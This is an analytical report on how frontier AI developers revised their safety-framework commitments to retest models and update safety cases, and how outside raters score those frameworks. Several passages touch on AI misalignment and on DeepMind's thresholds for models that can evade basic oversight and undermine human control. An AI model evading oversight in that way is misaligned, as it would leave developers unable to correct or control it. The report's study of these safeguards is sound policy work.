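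Karnofsky and his critics disagree partly about what makes an assessment honest. Karnofsky thinks people assess risk more truthfully when a bad result doesn't threaten the company. His critics would answer that a company with little to lose from a bad result also has little reason to act on it. Both effects are probably real. Outside review would help with either problem, because reviewers aren't under the same pressure as Anthropic's staff and can say publicly when the company ignores its own findings. The narrow conditions for compulsory review are therefore one of the weakest parts of version 3.0.

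### Four more revisions in 2026

Anthropic has since made it somewhat easier for a review to happen. Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report. It also changed who would receive the complete text, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

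Other changes loosened the timing requirements. Since July 2026, Risk Reports have only had to cover Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic publishes a report on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 June, a model released on 2 June can wait for the next report, which may not appear until 1 January, seven months after the model's release. Anthropic says it wants the reports to be more thorough than its system cards, and that last-minute additions made this harder. It gave much the same reason for lengthening the testing interval in 2024.

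Anthropic also narrowed the conditions for an analysis between reports. In version 3.0, it compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. By version 3.4, it was comparing the model with every model whose risks it had analysed publicly, including in a system card. If it has already publicly analysed a slightly weaker model, it need not analyse the new one separately, even if both are far more capable than any model in the last Risk Report. For internal models, only the risks of misalignment and automated research now trigger an analysis. A new ability to help with biological weapons would not, presumably because the public can't use an internal model, though someone might steal it.

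Anthropic has also changed its definition of a "highly capable" model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Outside review is compulsory only once a model meets this threshold, so Anthropic has no duty to commission one until its models have transformed its own research, unless the trust asks for it.

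In October 2026, METR published a close outside review of part of one of these reassessments, a Risk Report's section on misalignment, which is the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers never intended. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. But METR did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

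### Did Anthropic respond to its raters?

METR is the only rater that Anthropic credits by name in the policy, and the credit is for helping to invent this kind of document. In 2023, Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for "substantial advice and collaboration". In version 2.0, Anthropic again acknowledged METR's original idea and thanked "many external groups" without naming them. In the 2026 policy and changelog, Anthropic doesn't name any outside group as the reason for a change.

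Version 2.0 states that checks cover existing models, and this is the revision that most clearly matches a rater's criticism. Stein-Perlman had asked about this five months earlier, though Anthropic may already have found the mistake itself.

Nobody had asked for a longer testing interval. Anthropic said it had missed a deadline and wanted better tests, which is enough to explain the change. After SaferAI and Stein-Perlman criticised the change, Anthropic kept the wording for another sixteen months and then removed the testing schedule.

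Risk Reports partly match what SaferAI had asked for. They bring safeguards under regular review, and SaferAI had published low scores for safeguard monitoring in July and December 2025. The timing is consistent with SaferAI having influenced the change, but there are other good explanations. Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, and Anthropic was already writing sabotage reports for its latest models. The law was also moving toward similar reporting. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents are broadly consistent with the quarterly risk reports that SB 53 requires and with the reports due under the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, so the law didn't require it to put Risk Reports in this policy, but a company that has to collect the information anyway can publish more of it with little extra work.

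The small revisions of April 2026 are more likely to have been a response to outsiders, though not to the groups that publish scores. Williams and Freund had written that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet its remaining commitments, and that the conditions for independent review were too narrow. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause even when the policy didn't require it. It attributed the revision to "readers" who had noticed unclear language. Version 3.2 followed four weeks later and gave the trust the power to request a review. Both changes match the criticism in subject and timing, but neither goes as far as Williams and Freund wanted.

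SaferAI's main demand in 2024 was for measurable thresholds and specific safeguards, and Anthropic has since moved further from specifying safeguards. For future models, Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, because it has found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". The threshold for automated research includes numbers, but Anthropic has revised that definition twice since February and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

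## Revisions at Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta and G42

Anthropic has published each recent version of its policy with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows the changes. Most other companies explain less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that when a company publishes neither a change log nor its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is weakening a commitment.

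### Google DeepMind: "will" becomes "may"

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first contained the numerical testing aims that METR recorded. DeepMind dropped them in version 2.0 but added a process for keeping a model's safety case up to date.

The process applied to models that reached one of DeepMind's critical capability levels, its name for capability thresholds. DeepMind would design safeguards and write a safety case, a governance body would review the case before general release, and the company would revise the case afterwards. Google DeepMind (2025) called the process "more rigorous" when it announced the change. In the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) also listed the evidence that periodic reviews of the safeguards should draw on: misuse and attempted misuse, continued testing, monitoring and escalation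 statistics, and updated threat analysis.

Less than eight months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) made updates to the safety case optional, using the word "may", and left out the list of evidence. Version 3.1 (2026) kept the word "may".

| Subject | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case after release | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" |
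| Safeguards after release | Periodic reviews using four kinds of evidence, with optional updates | Optional updates, in the same words as for the safety case | Optional updates, in the same words as for the safety case |
| Capability tests | DeepMind intends to test its most powerful models "regularly" | DeepMind reassesses a new version that is materially more capable | DeepMind reassesses such a version only if the gain could also undermine its case for accepting the risk |
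| The framework | Revisions "as appropriate" | "updated at least once a year" | "reviewed at least once a year" |

The September 2025 wording gives DeepMind two ways to avoid updating a safety case. It can decide that an update isn't necessary, and because of the word "may", it can decline to make one even if it is. In version 2.0, DeepMind committed to updating the safety case through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so a regulator could have asked why a safety case was unchanged a year after release. That version was still far from strict, since DeepMind set no interval for its reviews of safeguards, wrote only that they "should" take place, and left itself free not to change the safeguards afterwards.

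DeepMind strengthened other parts of the process in version 3.0. It extended the review of safety cases from general releases to external deployments more broadly and to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. It also promised to send material updates of a safety case to a governance body, but this applies only if DeepMind chooses to make an update.

SaferAI lowered DeepMind's score on its main criterion for safeguard monitoring after the September revision, apparently from 75% to 50%. DeepMind still shares first place, so the ranking alone does not show that DeepMind weakened its commitment.

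### How DeepMind retests models under version 3.1

The April 2026 revision affected capability tests more than safety cases. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind would reassess any materially more capable version of a model, because the gain might have undermined the company's justification for accepting the model's risks. Version 3.1 requires another full assessment only if the model is materially more capable and the company also believes that the gain could undermine that justification.

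Suppose a new version of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, writes software much better than the last one, but DeepMind believes it is still far from the threshold for cyberattacks. Version 3.0 of its framework would require DeepMind to assess the risk again, but version 3.1 would not. Under 3.1, DeepMind therefore has to judge whether the improvement might be dangerous before it runs the full set of tests for that danger. DeepMind writes that it may run lighter versions of those tests first, which would help, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

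Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework is better at catching gradual improvement than version 3.0, which did not specify a baseline for comparison. After a round of post-training (the training that follows a model's main training run), DeepMind compares the updated model with the last version of it that had a full assessment. Suppose DeepMind counts a gain of 10 points on a benchmark as material, and each update adds 4 points. No update would count if DeepMind compared it only with the one before, but under version 3.1 the third update counts because the total gain has reached 12 points.

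DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below its capability thresholds, to warn it that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next assessment. It doesn't state the interval between assessments, so outsiders can't judge whether the margin is large enough. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, DeepMind wrote that it might add further assessments if a model set off an alert while still quite far from the danger level. In version 3.1, it writes that it may update the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the threshold was too low, but it also lets the company respond to an alert by making future alerts less likely.

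When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, DeepMind tested more often and introduced safeguards sooner, according to an evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025). This shows that DeepMind can test more often without a fixed schedule, though an outsider reading the framework could not have predicted how much more often.

The most useful addition for reassessment concerns models that might undermine human control. In version 3.1, DeepMind introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. DeepMind "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of any such model, including its high-risk uses inside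 the company. This commitment doesn't depend on a new version of the model, so it fills part of the gap in the passages METR quoted, where DeepMind would reassess only after something changed.

DeepMind doesn't say how often "periodic" is, and it is hard to know when the duty begins. A GovAI review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition of the threshold that triggers the duty "notably vague" and points out that DeepMind doesn't explain which tests it would use. The review describes this threshold as arguably the most important of the new ones to get right.

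DeepMind now promises to review its framework every year, whereas it previously promised to update it. This probably weakens the commitment only slightly, since a company could satisfy a duty to update with trivial edits. But a review, unlike an update, can take place without anyone outside the company knowing. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, more than five months after its publication, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

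### DeepMind's reasons

DeepMind has published reasons for its revisions but has not explained the change from "will" to "may". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) attribute the update to work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from using earlier versions, and evolving best practice. They don't name a rater. In a short addition to the post in April 2026, the company explains that the tracked capability levels should help it spot less extreme risks sooner.

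European law had a more visible influence. DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework seven weeks after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The framework calls for retesting when a change may have "materially undermined" the justification for accepting a risk, a phrase also found in the Code of Practice. Like the Code, it does not require DeepMind to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The section on yearly updates also referred to managing "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, which DeepMind removed in version 3.1. Almost everywhere else, version 3.0 referred to "severe" risk.

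DeepMind hasn't said why it made its safety-case updates optional, but a plausible reason is that it feared penalties for breaking its own framework, with SB 53 about three months from taking effect. The GovAI review notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has not written a separate framework for its legal duties, so any cautious legal drafting would appear in this one. The Code doesn't explain the decision, because it requires developers to update their Model Reports when the justification no longer holds.

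DeepMind may have added the change log in version 3.1 in response to SaferAI, which in December 2025 criticised revisions that came without change logs or reasons. Version 3.0 had listed only the dates of earlier versions, but four months after the criticism DeepMind published a list of six changes. By then, however, SB 53 required large developers to publish a justification for any material modification, which explains the log at least as well. The log also leaves out the two changes most relevant to reassessment. It doesn't mention the switch from updating the framework to reviewing it, or the extra condition for retesting, unless "more detail on our risk management process" covers that condition.

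### xAI: a draft and its replacement

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and replaced it in August. Stelling and colleagues found that in the later version xAI had changed "would" to "may" and dropped external testing of its safeguards. Its overall score from SaferAI fell by two points.

The comparison is slightly unfair to xAI, because a company can be bolder in a draft than in a policy it intends to follow. The draft's conditional "would" was never a strong promise, and the August version had a more definite status despite its weaker wording.

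xAI's decision to give up outside tests of its safeguards is harder to defend, because it came at about the time the company began to rely on those safeguards to show that its most powerful models were safe.

xAI published the new framework about a month after SaferAI's second round of ratings. If xAI read them, it moved in the opposite direction on both points. The AI Act's duties had begun on 2 August, which may explain why xAI replaced its draft that month, but nothing in the Act or the Code of Practice gave it a reason to remove external testing.

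### OpenAI and unknown risks

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, set up a workstream to identify new categories of catastrophic risk. The company dropped the workstream from version 2, published in April 2025.

Such a workstream makes somebody responsible for looking beyond the existing list of dangers. Version 2 does include research categories, which are abilities that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet treat as established sources of severe harm. These give the company an early view of some risks, but it still needs a way to find risks that the categories leave out.

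In the same revision, OpenAI dropped its compute-based testing rule, so it weakened its commitments both to test during rapid growth and to search for unlisted dangers.

There is little reason to think that a rater or the law led OpenAI to drop the workstream. SaferAI had published its first ratings six months earlier, but it recommends that companies search for unknown risks, and OpenAI did the opposite. The AI Act's duties had not yet begun, and SB 53 was not yet law.

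OpenAI has since published a separate framework to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the AI Act, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. SaferAI's 2025 scores and METR's inventory cover only the older document, the Preparedness Framework. The Code of Practice expects signatories to look for unlisted risks, so a company could restore a commitment to do so in a compliance document without improving the policy that raters usually read. Readers now have to compare both documents to know what OpenAI has promised. GovAI's researchers have argued that the separation was unnecessary.

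### Meta's second framework

Meta's 2025 framework, which includes expert workshops, earned SaferAI's highest scores for dealing with new risks. Meta replaced it in April 2026 with a version that the company's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as "significantly updated and more rigorous".

Meta has kept the workshops in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It still describes them as "periodic", without giving an interval, and still warns that their format may vary. It adds that literature reviews, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses may reveal new risks. To enter the framework, a risk must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about in the same way without general-purpose AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly could fail the last criterion, in which case Meta would deal with it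 through other processes.

Two of Meta's changes address specific complaints from SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues had noted that Meta's framework didn't mention loss of control, and Meta has now added it as a risk domain. They had also objected that Meta's process for new risks began only when a model could enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from start to finish. Meta has changed its main standard from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. For example, if a model could automate one difficult step that currently holds cyberattackers back, Meta would count this as evidence of higher risk, even if the model couldn't carry out the rest of the attack.

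Meta made both changes within four months of SaferAI's paper, but they also fit the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model would "materially contribute" to mass casualties or very large losses, which is close to Meta's new standard. SB 53 and the Code of Practice both cover loss of control, and Microsoft also added thresholds for it in 2026. Since both companies made this change in the same year, a shared legal duty is a more likely cause than a rating. Meta doesn't credit a rater in its change log, which describes the changes in some detail but gives few reasons for them.

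#### When Meta will reopen an assessment

Meta now publishes a preparedness report when it releases a frontier model, covering its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. Meta also lists several later events that call for another report "as appropriate". They include an update that uses substantially more compute than the last version with a published report, and new tools or software that materially increase a released model's dangerous abilities.

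Meta also promises to update an existing report "promptly" if circumstances change enough to materially alter its earlier assessment. Its examples are a major incident involving the model and a decision to publish the weights of a model previously available only through Meta's products. This comes close to a commitment to reopen a safety case, and it could apply to a model that hasn't changed. If users found a reliable way around the filters of a two-year-old model and caused serious harm with it, Meta would have to revise its report, whereas DeepMind could leave its safety case as it was.

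Meta's provision still depends on Meta's own judgement of which changes are material. A model with smaller changes keeps the original model's risk rating, even if the changes make it more capable in a dangerous domain. Several such changes could add up to a large improvement, and comparing total compute is the only way Meta gives of detecting this.

Meta promises to keep monitoring after release whether its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse work. It gives an example of a measurable standard based on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests that could support the development of biological weapons. Meta expects the model to refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks. An outsider could run the same kind of test a year later to check whether the model still met the standard. Meta doesn't commit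 to doing this itself, and writes only that it "may" periodically re-evaluate its safeguards and may reassess some models after it revises the framework.

SaferAI gave Meta 0% for evaluation frequency, and the new framework contains nothing that would clearly raise the score. Meta typically repeats its tests as a model nears the end of training and adds tests as its abilities grow, but it sets no schedule for testing models already in use. The only fixed interval is for revisiting the framework itself, which Meta promises in one section to review at least once a year and update as appropriate, and in another to update at least every twelve months.

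Other changes more clearly follow the law. Meta will regularly assess the risks of using its models internally and, where appropriate, send summaries to the authorities, much as SB 53 requires. It will also update the framework early if it has reason to believe that "its adequacy or our adherence to it has been materially undermined". DeepMind uses almost the same words, which suggests both companies took them from the Code.

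A bad result now has milder consequences at Meta. Under the 2025 framework, Meta's response to a critical risk was "Stop", and its response to a high risk was "Do not release". These are now "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta can proceed in both cases if it shows that its safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level or lower. Safeguard tests therefore matter much more than before, because a high-risk model that Meta would previously have withheld may now be in use, protected by filters that could become less effective.

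### G42: help before the rating

SaferAI had its most direct influence at G42, where it helped write the company's framework. SaferAI then ranked that framework third in its ratings. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in their paper.

Disclosing the conflict of interest doesn't remove it. All six authors worked at SaferAI, and the people who reviewed the scores were part of the same group. An independent scorer for G42 would have been a better safeguard. Anyone who suspects SaferAI was generous can still check its published reasons for each score.

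The individual scores don't suggest obvious favouritism. G42 scores half as much as the leading companies on safeguard monitoring and zero on the criterion for gains after training. SaferAI could easily have raised these scores if it had wanted to make G42 look good. The low scores also show that a rater's help doesn't guarantee a framework that meets its standards. G42 may have rejected some of the advice, or SaferAI may have given less help with reassessment than with other subjects.

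Of the five companies, G42 comes closest to meeting the conditions for attributing a provision to a rater. SaferAI acknowledges its role, and it was involved before G42 published the framework. The law is a weak alternative explanation, since the AI Act's duties had not begun when METR included G42's framework in its March 2025 inventory, and SB 53 had not been enacted. G42's promise at the Seoul summit explains why it published a framework, while SaferAI's help probably explains some of the content. The public record doesn't establish which passages SaferAI wrote or suggested. The case shows that a company will accept a rater's help with a first draft, but it is not evidence that a poor score leads a company to revise an existing framework.

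### How much flexibility is reasonable?

Companies have good arguments for flexible wording. Google DeepMind writes in version 3.1 of its framework that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its judgements will often be partly subjective. It can't always anticipate which safeguards will suit models more capable than today's, and may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold. Meta has no fixed set of tests because new methods keep replacing old ones. A company that wrote a detailed testing plan into its framework could be legally bound to carry out tests it no longer believed in. Anthropic has already had trouble with a rigid rule, when a three-month deadline in its first policy led to rushed work.

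Loose wording makes a company harder to hold to account and can also hide later changes. Stelling and colleagues argue that if a company states explicitly how much risk it will accept, any later weakening is visible. SaferAI could identify DeepMind's change from "will" to "may" only because version 2.0 had used the firmer word.

Several companies also measure their risks partly against what competitors do. When DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it can consider whether another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker protections. This makes sense for a single decision, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when people can already use the first. But if one company releases a poorly protected model, a second can reassess its own and conclude that it needs fewer safeguards, and a third can then cite both as reasons to do the same. Stelling and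 colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively in this way. Reassessment would then make models less safe over time, even if every company followed its framework exactly.

The uncertainty that companies describe is mostly about how to test a model and which safeguards to use, which is a much weaker reason to leave open whether they will reassess the model at all. Meta separates the two questions in its rule on preparedness reports. It "will" update a report when circumstances materially change its assessment, but it remains free to choose the tests and decide what counts as material. DeepMind could do the same by replacing "may" with "will" and naming the kinds of evidence that require an update, as it did for safeguard reviews in version 2.0. It could also keep a dated record of each time it considered an update and decided against one, which would add little work and give a regulator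 something to check.

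## Where the ratings disagree and what they cannot show

In December 2025, METR found a provision on evaluation frequency in nine of the twelve published frameworks, while SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for evaluation frequency. The table shows METR's mark beside the score from the appendix to SaferAI's study (Stelling et al., criterion 3.2.1.2). The last column summarises what prompts each company to test.

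| Company | METR's mark | SaferAI's score | What leads to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Present | 100% | Six months, or fourfold growth in effective compute |
| Naver | Present | 90% | Three months, or a sixfold rise in performance |
| Microsoft | Present | 75% | Six months |
| G42 | Present | 50% | Testing "throughout the model lifecycle" |
| Magic | Present | 50% | A coding score above 50% |
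| Google DeepMind | Present | 10% | Meaningful new capabilities |
| Amazon | Present | 0% | A major update |
| Meta | Present | 0% | Strong results on a first checkpoint |
| OpenAI | Present | 0% | A significant change in deployment or capabilities |
| Cohere | Absent | 0% | None stated |
| Nvidia | Absent | 0% | None stated |
| xAI | Absent | 0% | None stated |

METR and SaferAI both give Cohere, Nvidia and xAI no credit, but they disagree about Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. None of these four companies sets an interval between tests. METR gives credit for almost any statement about when tests take place, including a rule that depends on a change in the model, while SaferAI looks for tests that a company repeats regularly.

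Different definitions don't explain every score. SaferAI gave Amazon 0%, although Amazon writes that it evaluates models "on an ongoing basis" and runs "maximal capability evaluations", the kind of effort SaferAI's criterion calls for. A score of 10%, which SaferAI gives for a minimal reference, would fit its scale better, and DeepMind got 10% for a similar rule.

If a score of 50% or more counts as finding the provision, SaferAI finds it in five of the twelve frameworks and METR finds it in nine. They agree about eight of the twelve, which is only moderately better than chance, since five marks and nine marks assigned at random would agree on five or six on average. In all four disagreements, METR finds the provision and SaferAI scores it below 50%. The three frameworks without METR's mark all score 0% with SaferAI. METR's mark therefore works as a first filter, and SaferAI's score helps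 to separate the nine frameworks that pass it.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI rates Meta just above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch rated DeepMind far higher than Meta, 20% to 5% in the figures that Stelling and colleagues quote. (AI Lab Watch's site showed 21% for DeepMind in July 2025.) The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also rates DeepMind higher, with a C to Meta's D+, as did the previous edition, with a C to Meta's D.

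Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each group counts. They score only the promises in a framework, and they found that Meta's were more explicit on risk modelling and monitoring after release, while DeepMind's wording left more to the company's discretion. The other two raters also credit safety research and published test results, and DeepMind has more of both.

The grades in the Index fit this explanation. DeepMind scores higher than Meta in all six areas that the Index grades, but on safety frameworks, the area closest to what SaferAI rates, they are only one step apart, at C and C-. On information sharing they are four steps apart, at B- and D+. The comparison between the Index and SaferAI's ratings is imperfect because both companies replaced their frameworks in April 2026, so the institute's reviewers graded newer documents than SaferAI did.

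Meta's small lead over DeepMind in SaferAI's scores is also the net result of several larger differences. With the weights and scores in the appendix, Meta gains about 2.8 points in the overall score from risk modelling and 2.1 from its promise to stop development if it can't control a risk. DeepMind gains 2.5 points from covering more of the known risks and almost 1.8 from risk treatment, the dimension that contains most of the criteria on reassessment. A different judgement on any of these could have changed the order. Meta has also since weakened its promise to stop development.

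Someone who wants to know which of the two companies retests its models more often can't find out from any of these rankings.

### How stable the scores are

Stelling and colleagues accept that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always sharp, and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. On the criterion about stopping development, moving from one of these ratings to the other changes a company's overall score by 0.8 points, which is most of Meta's lead over DeepMind. The ten-point gap between Anthropic and third-placed G42 is much more secure, because closing it would take many disagreements in the same direction.

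Two researchers reviewed every score after a colleague had given it. This is a weaker check than having them score separately, because a reviewer who sees a score of 50% needs a reason to change it. Stelling and colleagues' account of their method doesn't include how often the reviewers disagreed at the start, so outsiders can't estimate how much the result depends on who did the scoring.

Some scores changed even though the frameworks hadn't. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) prepared an evidence sheet on risk identification for its Index, with scores for five companies under SaferAI's numbering and weights, apparently SaferAI's own from that month. OpenAI's score for justifying which risks it leaves out rose from 10% in that sheet to 50% in SaferAI's later paper, and its score for covering known risks rose from 50% to 75%. On governance, OpenAI's score for its procedure for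 deciding whether to go ahead with a model rose from 50% in the Institute's sheet to 75% in the paper, and Anthropic's score for saying who is responsible for each risk rose from 25% to 50%. OpenAI had published its framework in April 2025 and Anthropic in May, and neither company revised it before the paper came out.

Seven criteria can be compared directly across the two sheets. Of the fourteen scores for OpenAI and Anthropic, five rose and nine stayed the same. The later scores may well be better, since several people had reviewed them by then. But Stelling and colleagues offer their scores as a baseline for tracking companies over time, and anyone who compared the two sets would see progress at OpenAI where the text had not changed.

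The peer ceiling also fell from 54% to 51% between versions of the paper, and the appendix of the March 2026 revision gives 52%. The lower figures probably come from an error in the score for risk analysis and evaluation. Instead of the combined 39%, the revised text gives 28%, which is OpenAI's score in that dimension, and the appendix gives 30%, which is Meta's. Someone seems to have entered the best company's score instead of the combined one.

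This affects the paper's conclusion about risk analysis, where Stelling and colleagues take the small gap between the ceiling and the median (11 percentage points) as a sign that the industry lacks robust approaches. With a ceiling of 39%, the gap would be 22 points, so companies could learn more from each other here than the paper suggests. The appendix also puts five companies (Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) one point higher overall than the main text does. Most frameworks still score badly, but these discrepancies are a good reason to ignore differences of a point or two.

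Seven experts graded the companies for the Index, but not every expert graded every area, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute publishes the average grades but keeps individual grades confidential. A C could therefore mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave a B and others a D.

### Shared evidence and outside ties

The Future of Life Institute's own panel scores safety frameworks, but it uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied. If SaferAI overlooked a passage on retesting, the panel could easily miss it too. The two groups rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the same order on frameworks, except that Meta and Google DeepMind switch places. Because the groups share indicators and evidence, their similar rankings are only weak confirmation that either group is right.

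The July 2025 sheets included the percentages, which could have swayed the panel towards SaferAI's view. In a sheet for the next edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) set the companies' policies beside the relevant measures of the EU's Code of Practice, giving reviewers a second standard.

The Index also reuses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and adds newer work. Both raters put DeepMind well ahead of Meta, partly because they counted many of the same papers.

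The people overlap too. Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, who worked on SaferAI's ratings, co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) with, among others, Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley and Robert Trager, who sits on the Index's panel. This is normal in a small field and doesn't suggest anyone coordinated their scores. But people who write together tend to share ideas about what a good framework contains, so their separate ratings may all leave out the same things.

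Another concern is that some analysts have ties to the companies. METR works with several of the developers in its inventory, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The institute chose its panel partly for having no conflicts of interest, but the institute itself is not neutral about AI. Axios notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share its worries. Such a panel would probably grade every company severely, but it is less clear that it would favour one over another.

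The Index's information-sharing indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company can refuse to sign that call for reasons unrelated to how it tests its models. When xAI skipped the survey for the first time, it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers also had serious complaints about its safety work, so the missing answers may explain little of the fall, but readers can't tell how much each contributed.

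### Proposals for better ratings

Most companies had not yet published a safety framework when Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way to grade them in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Graders would mark each framework from A to F on seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. They would use 21 indicators as a guide to what to look for. For example, a framework is robust if it allows for the chance that tests miss a danger or that safeguards work less well than expected.

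None of the 21 indicators measures how often a company tests its models, but several relate to reassessment. Under robustness, graders would check whether the company keeps its framework under review and, ideally, states the conditions under which the framework remains valid. They would also look for safety margins, which matter more when tests are far apart. Under compliance, they would look for ways of tracking how often and how well staff keep the company's commitments. A log of completed retests would count here, so this is the closest thing in the rubric to a check that tests take place.

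Grading feasibility would account for unrealistic deadlines, which SaferAI's criterion misses. Alaga and colleagues warn that such deadlines can undermine a commitment. Anthropic's original three-month interval would score well on SaferAI's criterion, but graders using the rubric could mark it down for feasibility because it led to rushed work. They could give Anthropic's later six-month interval a higher grade for feasibility and a lower one for robustness, which would fairly reflect the trade-off.

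The rubric advises against a single overall grade, because a framework that fails on credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it earned As on every other criterion. For anyone who still wants one, it suggests multiplying weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, the three groups of criteria. Suppose one company scores 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.1 for adherence and 0.8 for assurance, and another scores 0.6 for all three. Both average 0.6, but the first company's product is 0.072 and the second's is 0.216. Multiplying therefore ranks a decent testing schedule that a company will probably follow above an excellent one that it is unlikely to follow. The weights would not affect how companies compare, however, because the same three constants would multiply every company's result. Using the weights as exponents would solve this.

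Alaga and colleagues describe three ways to apply the rubric, including a survey and a Delphi study. In a survey, ideally of more than twenty independent experts, the organisers would report the average grade and could also publish how far the experts disagreed, which the Index doesn't do. In a Delphi study, the experts would grade the frameworks, read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them at a workshop and could then change their grades. The discussion would help in a case like Meta's, where METR finds the provision and SaferAI gives 0%, because it would show whether the experts had read the text differently or used different definitions. A drawback is that participants may defer to the best-known expert instead of following the best argument.

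In the third method, an audit, graders see confidential documents, interview staff and may watch the tests. Only an audit would give them direct evidence about compliance, but it costs more and depends on the company's cooperation.

Jack Titus, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2024, proposed nine criteria that frameworks should meet, including clarity and robustness. For reassessment, clarity would presumably mean that an outsider can tell when the next test is due, and robustness would mean that the plan still works if an earlier test was wrong. Alaga and colleagues intended their rubric to improve on such criteria by also distinguishing levels of quality. According to Stelling and colleagues, neither paper applied its criteria to real frameworks. Alaga's paper grades five invented examples. SaferAI expects that a framework scoring high on its 65 criteria would also do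 well under both proposals, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A UC Berkeley assessment from April 2026 compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a list of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the assessors found that the four companies followed the practices to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and post-deployment management. This is consistent with SaferAI's low scores for safeguard monitoring. But managing a model after release can include handling incidents, monitoring users and withdrawing a product as well as retesting, so the finding doesn't show that retesting was the weak part. Google DeepMind and Meta also replaced their frameworks in April 2026.

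### Whether a promised test took place

No published rating measures what share of promised reassessments companies finished on time, or whether the results changed any decisions. To measure both, a rater would need to know each reassessment's deadline, completion date and result, what result the company had said in advance would require action, and what the company did afterward.

The effect on decisions is harder to measure. A retest that changes nothing may have confirmed that a model is still safe, so it would be wrong to count it as a failure. It is more useful to count how often a company strengthened its safeguards, restricted a model or delayed a release after a result crossed a threshold it had set. For companies that retest only after a significant change, such as OpenAI and Amazon, a rater would also need a list of the changes the company judged too small to require a retest. Without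 that list, a company could have a perfect record because it never decided that a retest was due.

The little evidence that exists comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic disclosed its three-day delay, and DeepMind reported that it tested more often after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold. Neither account is complete. The Future of Life Institute admits it can't independently verify such claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

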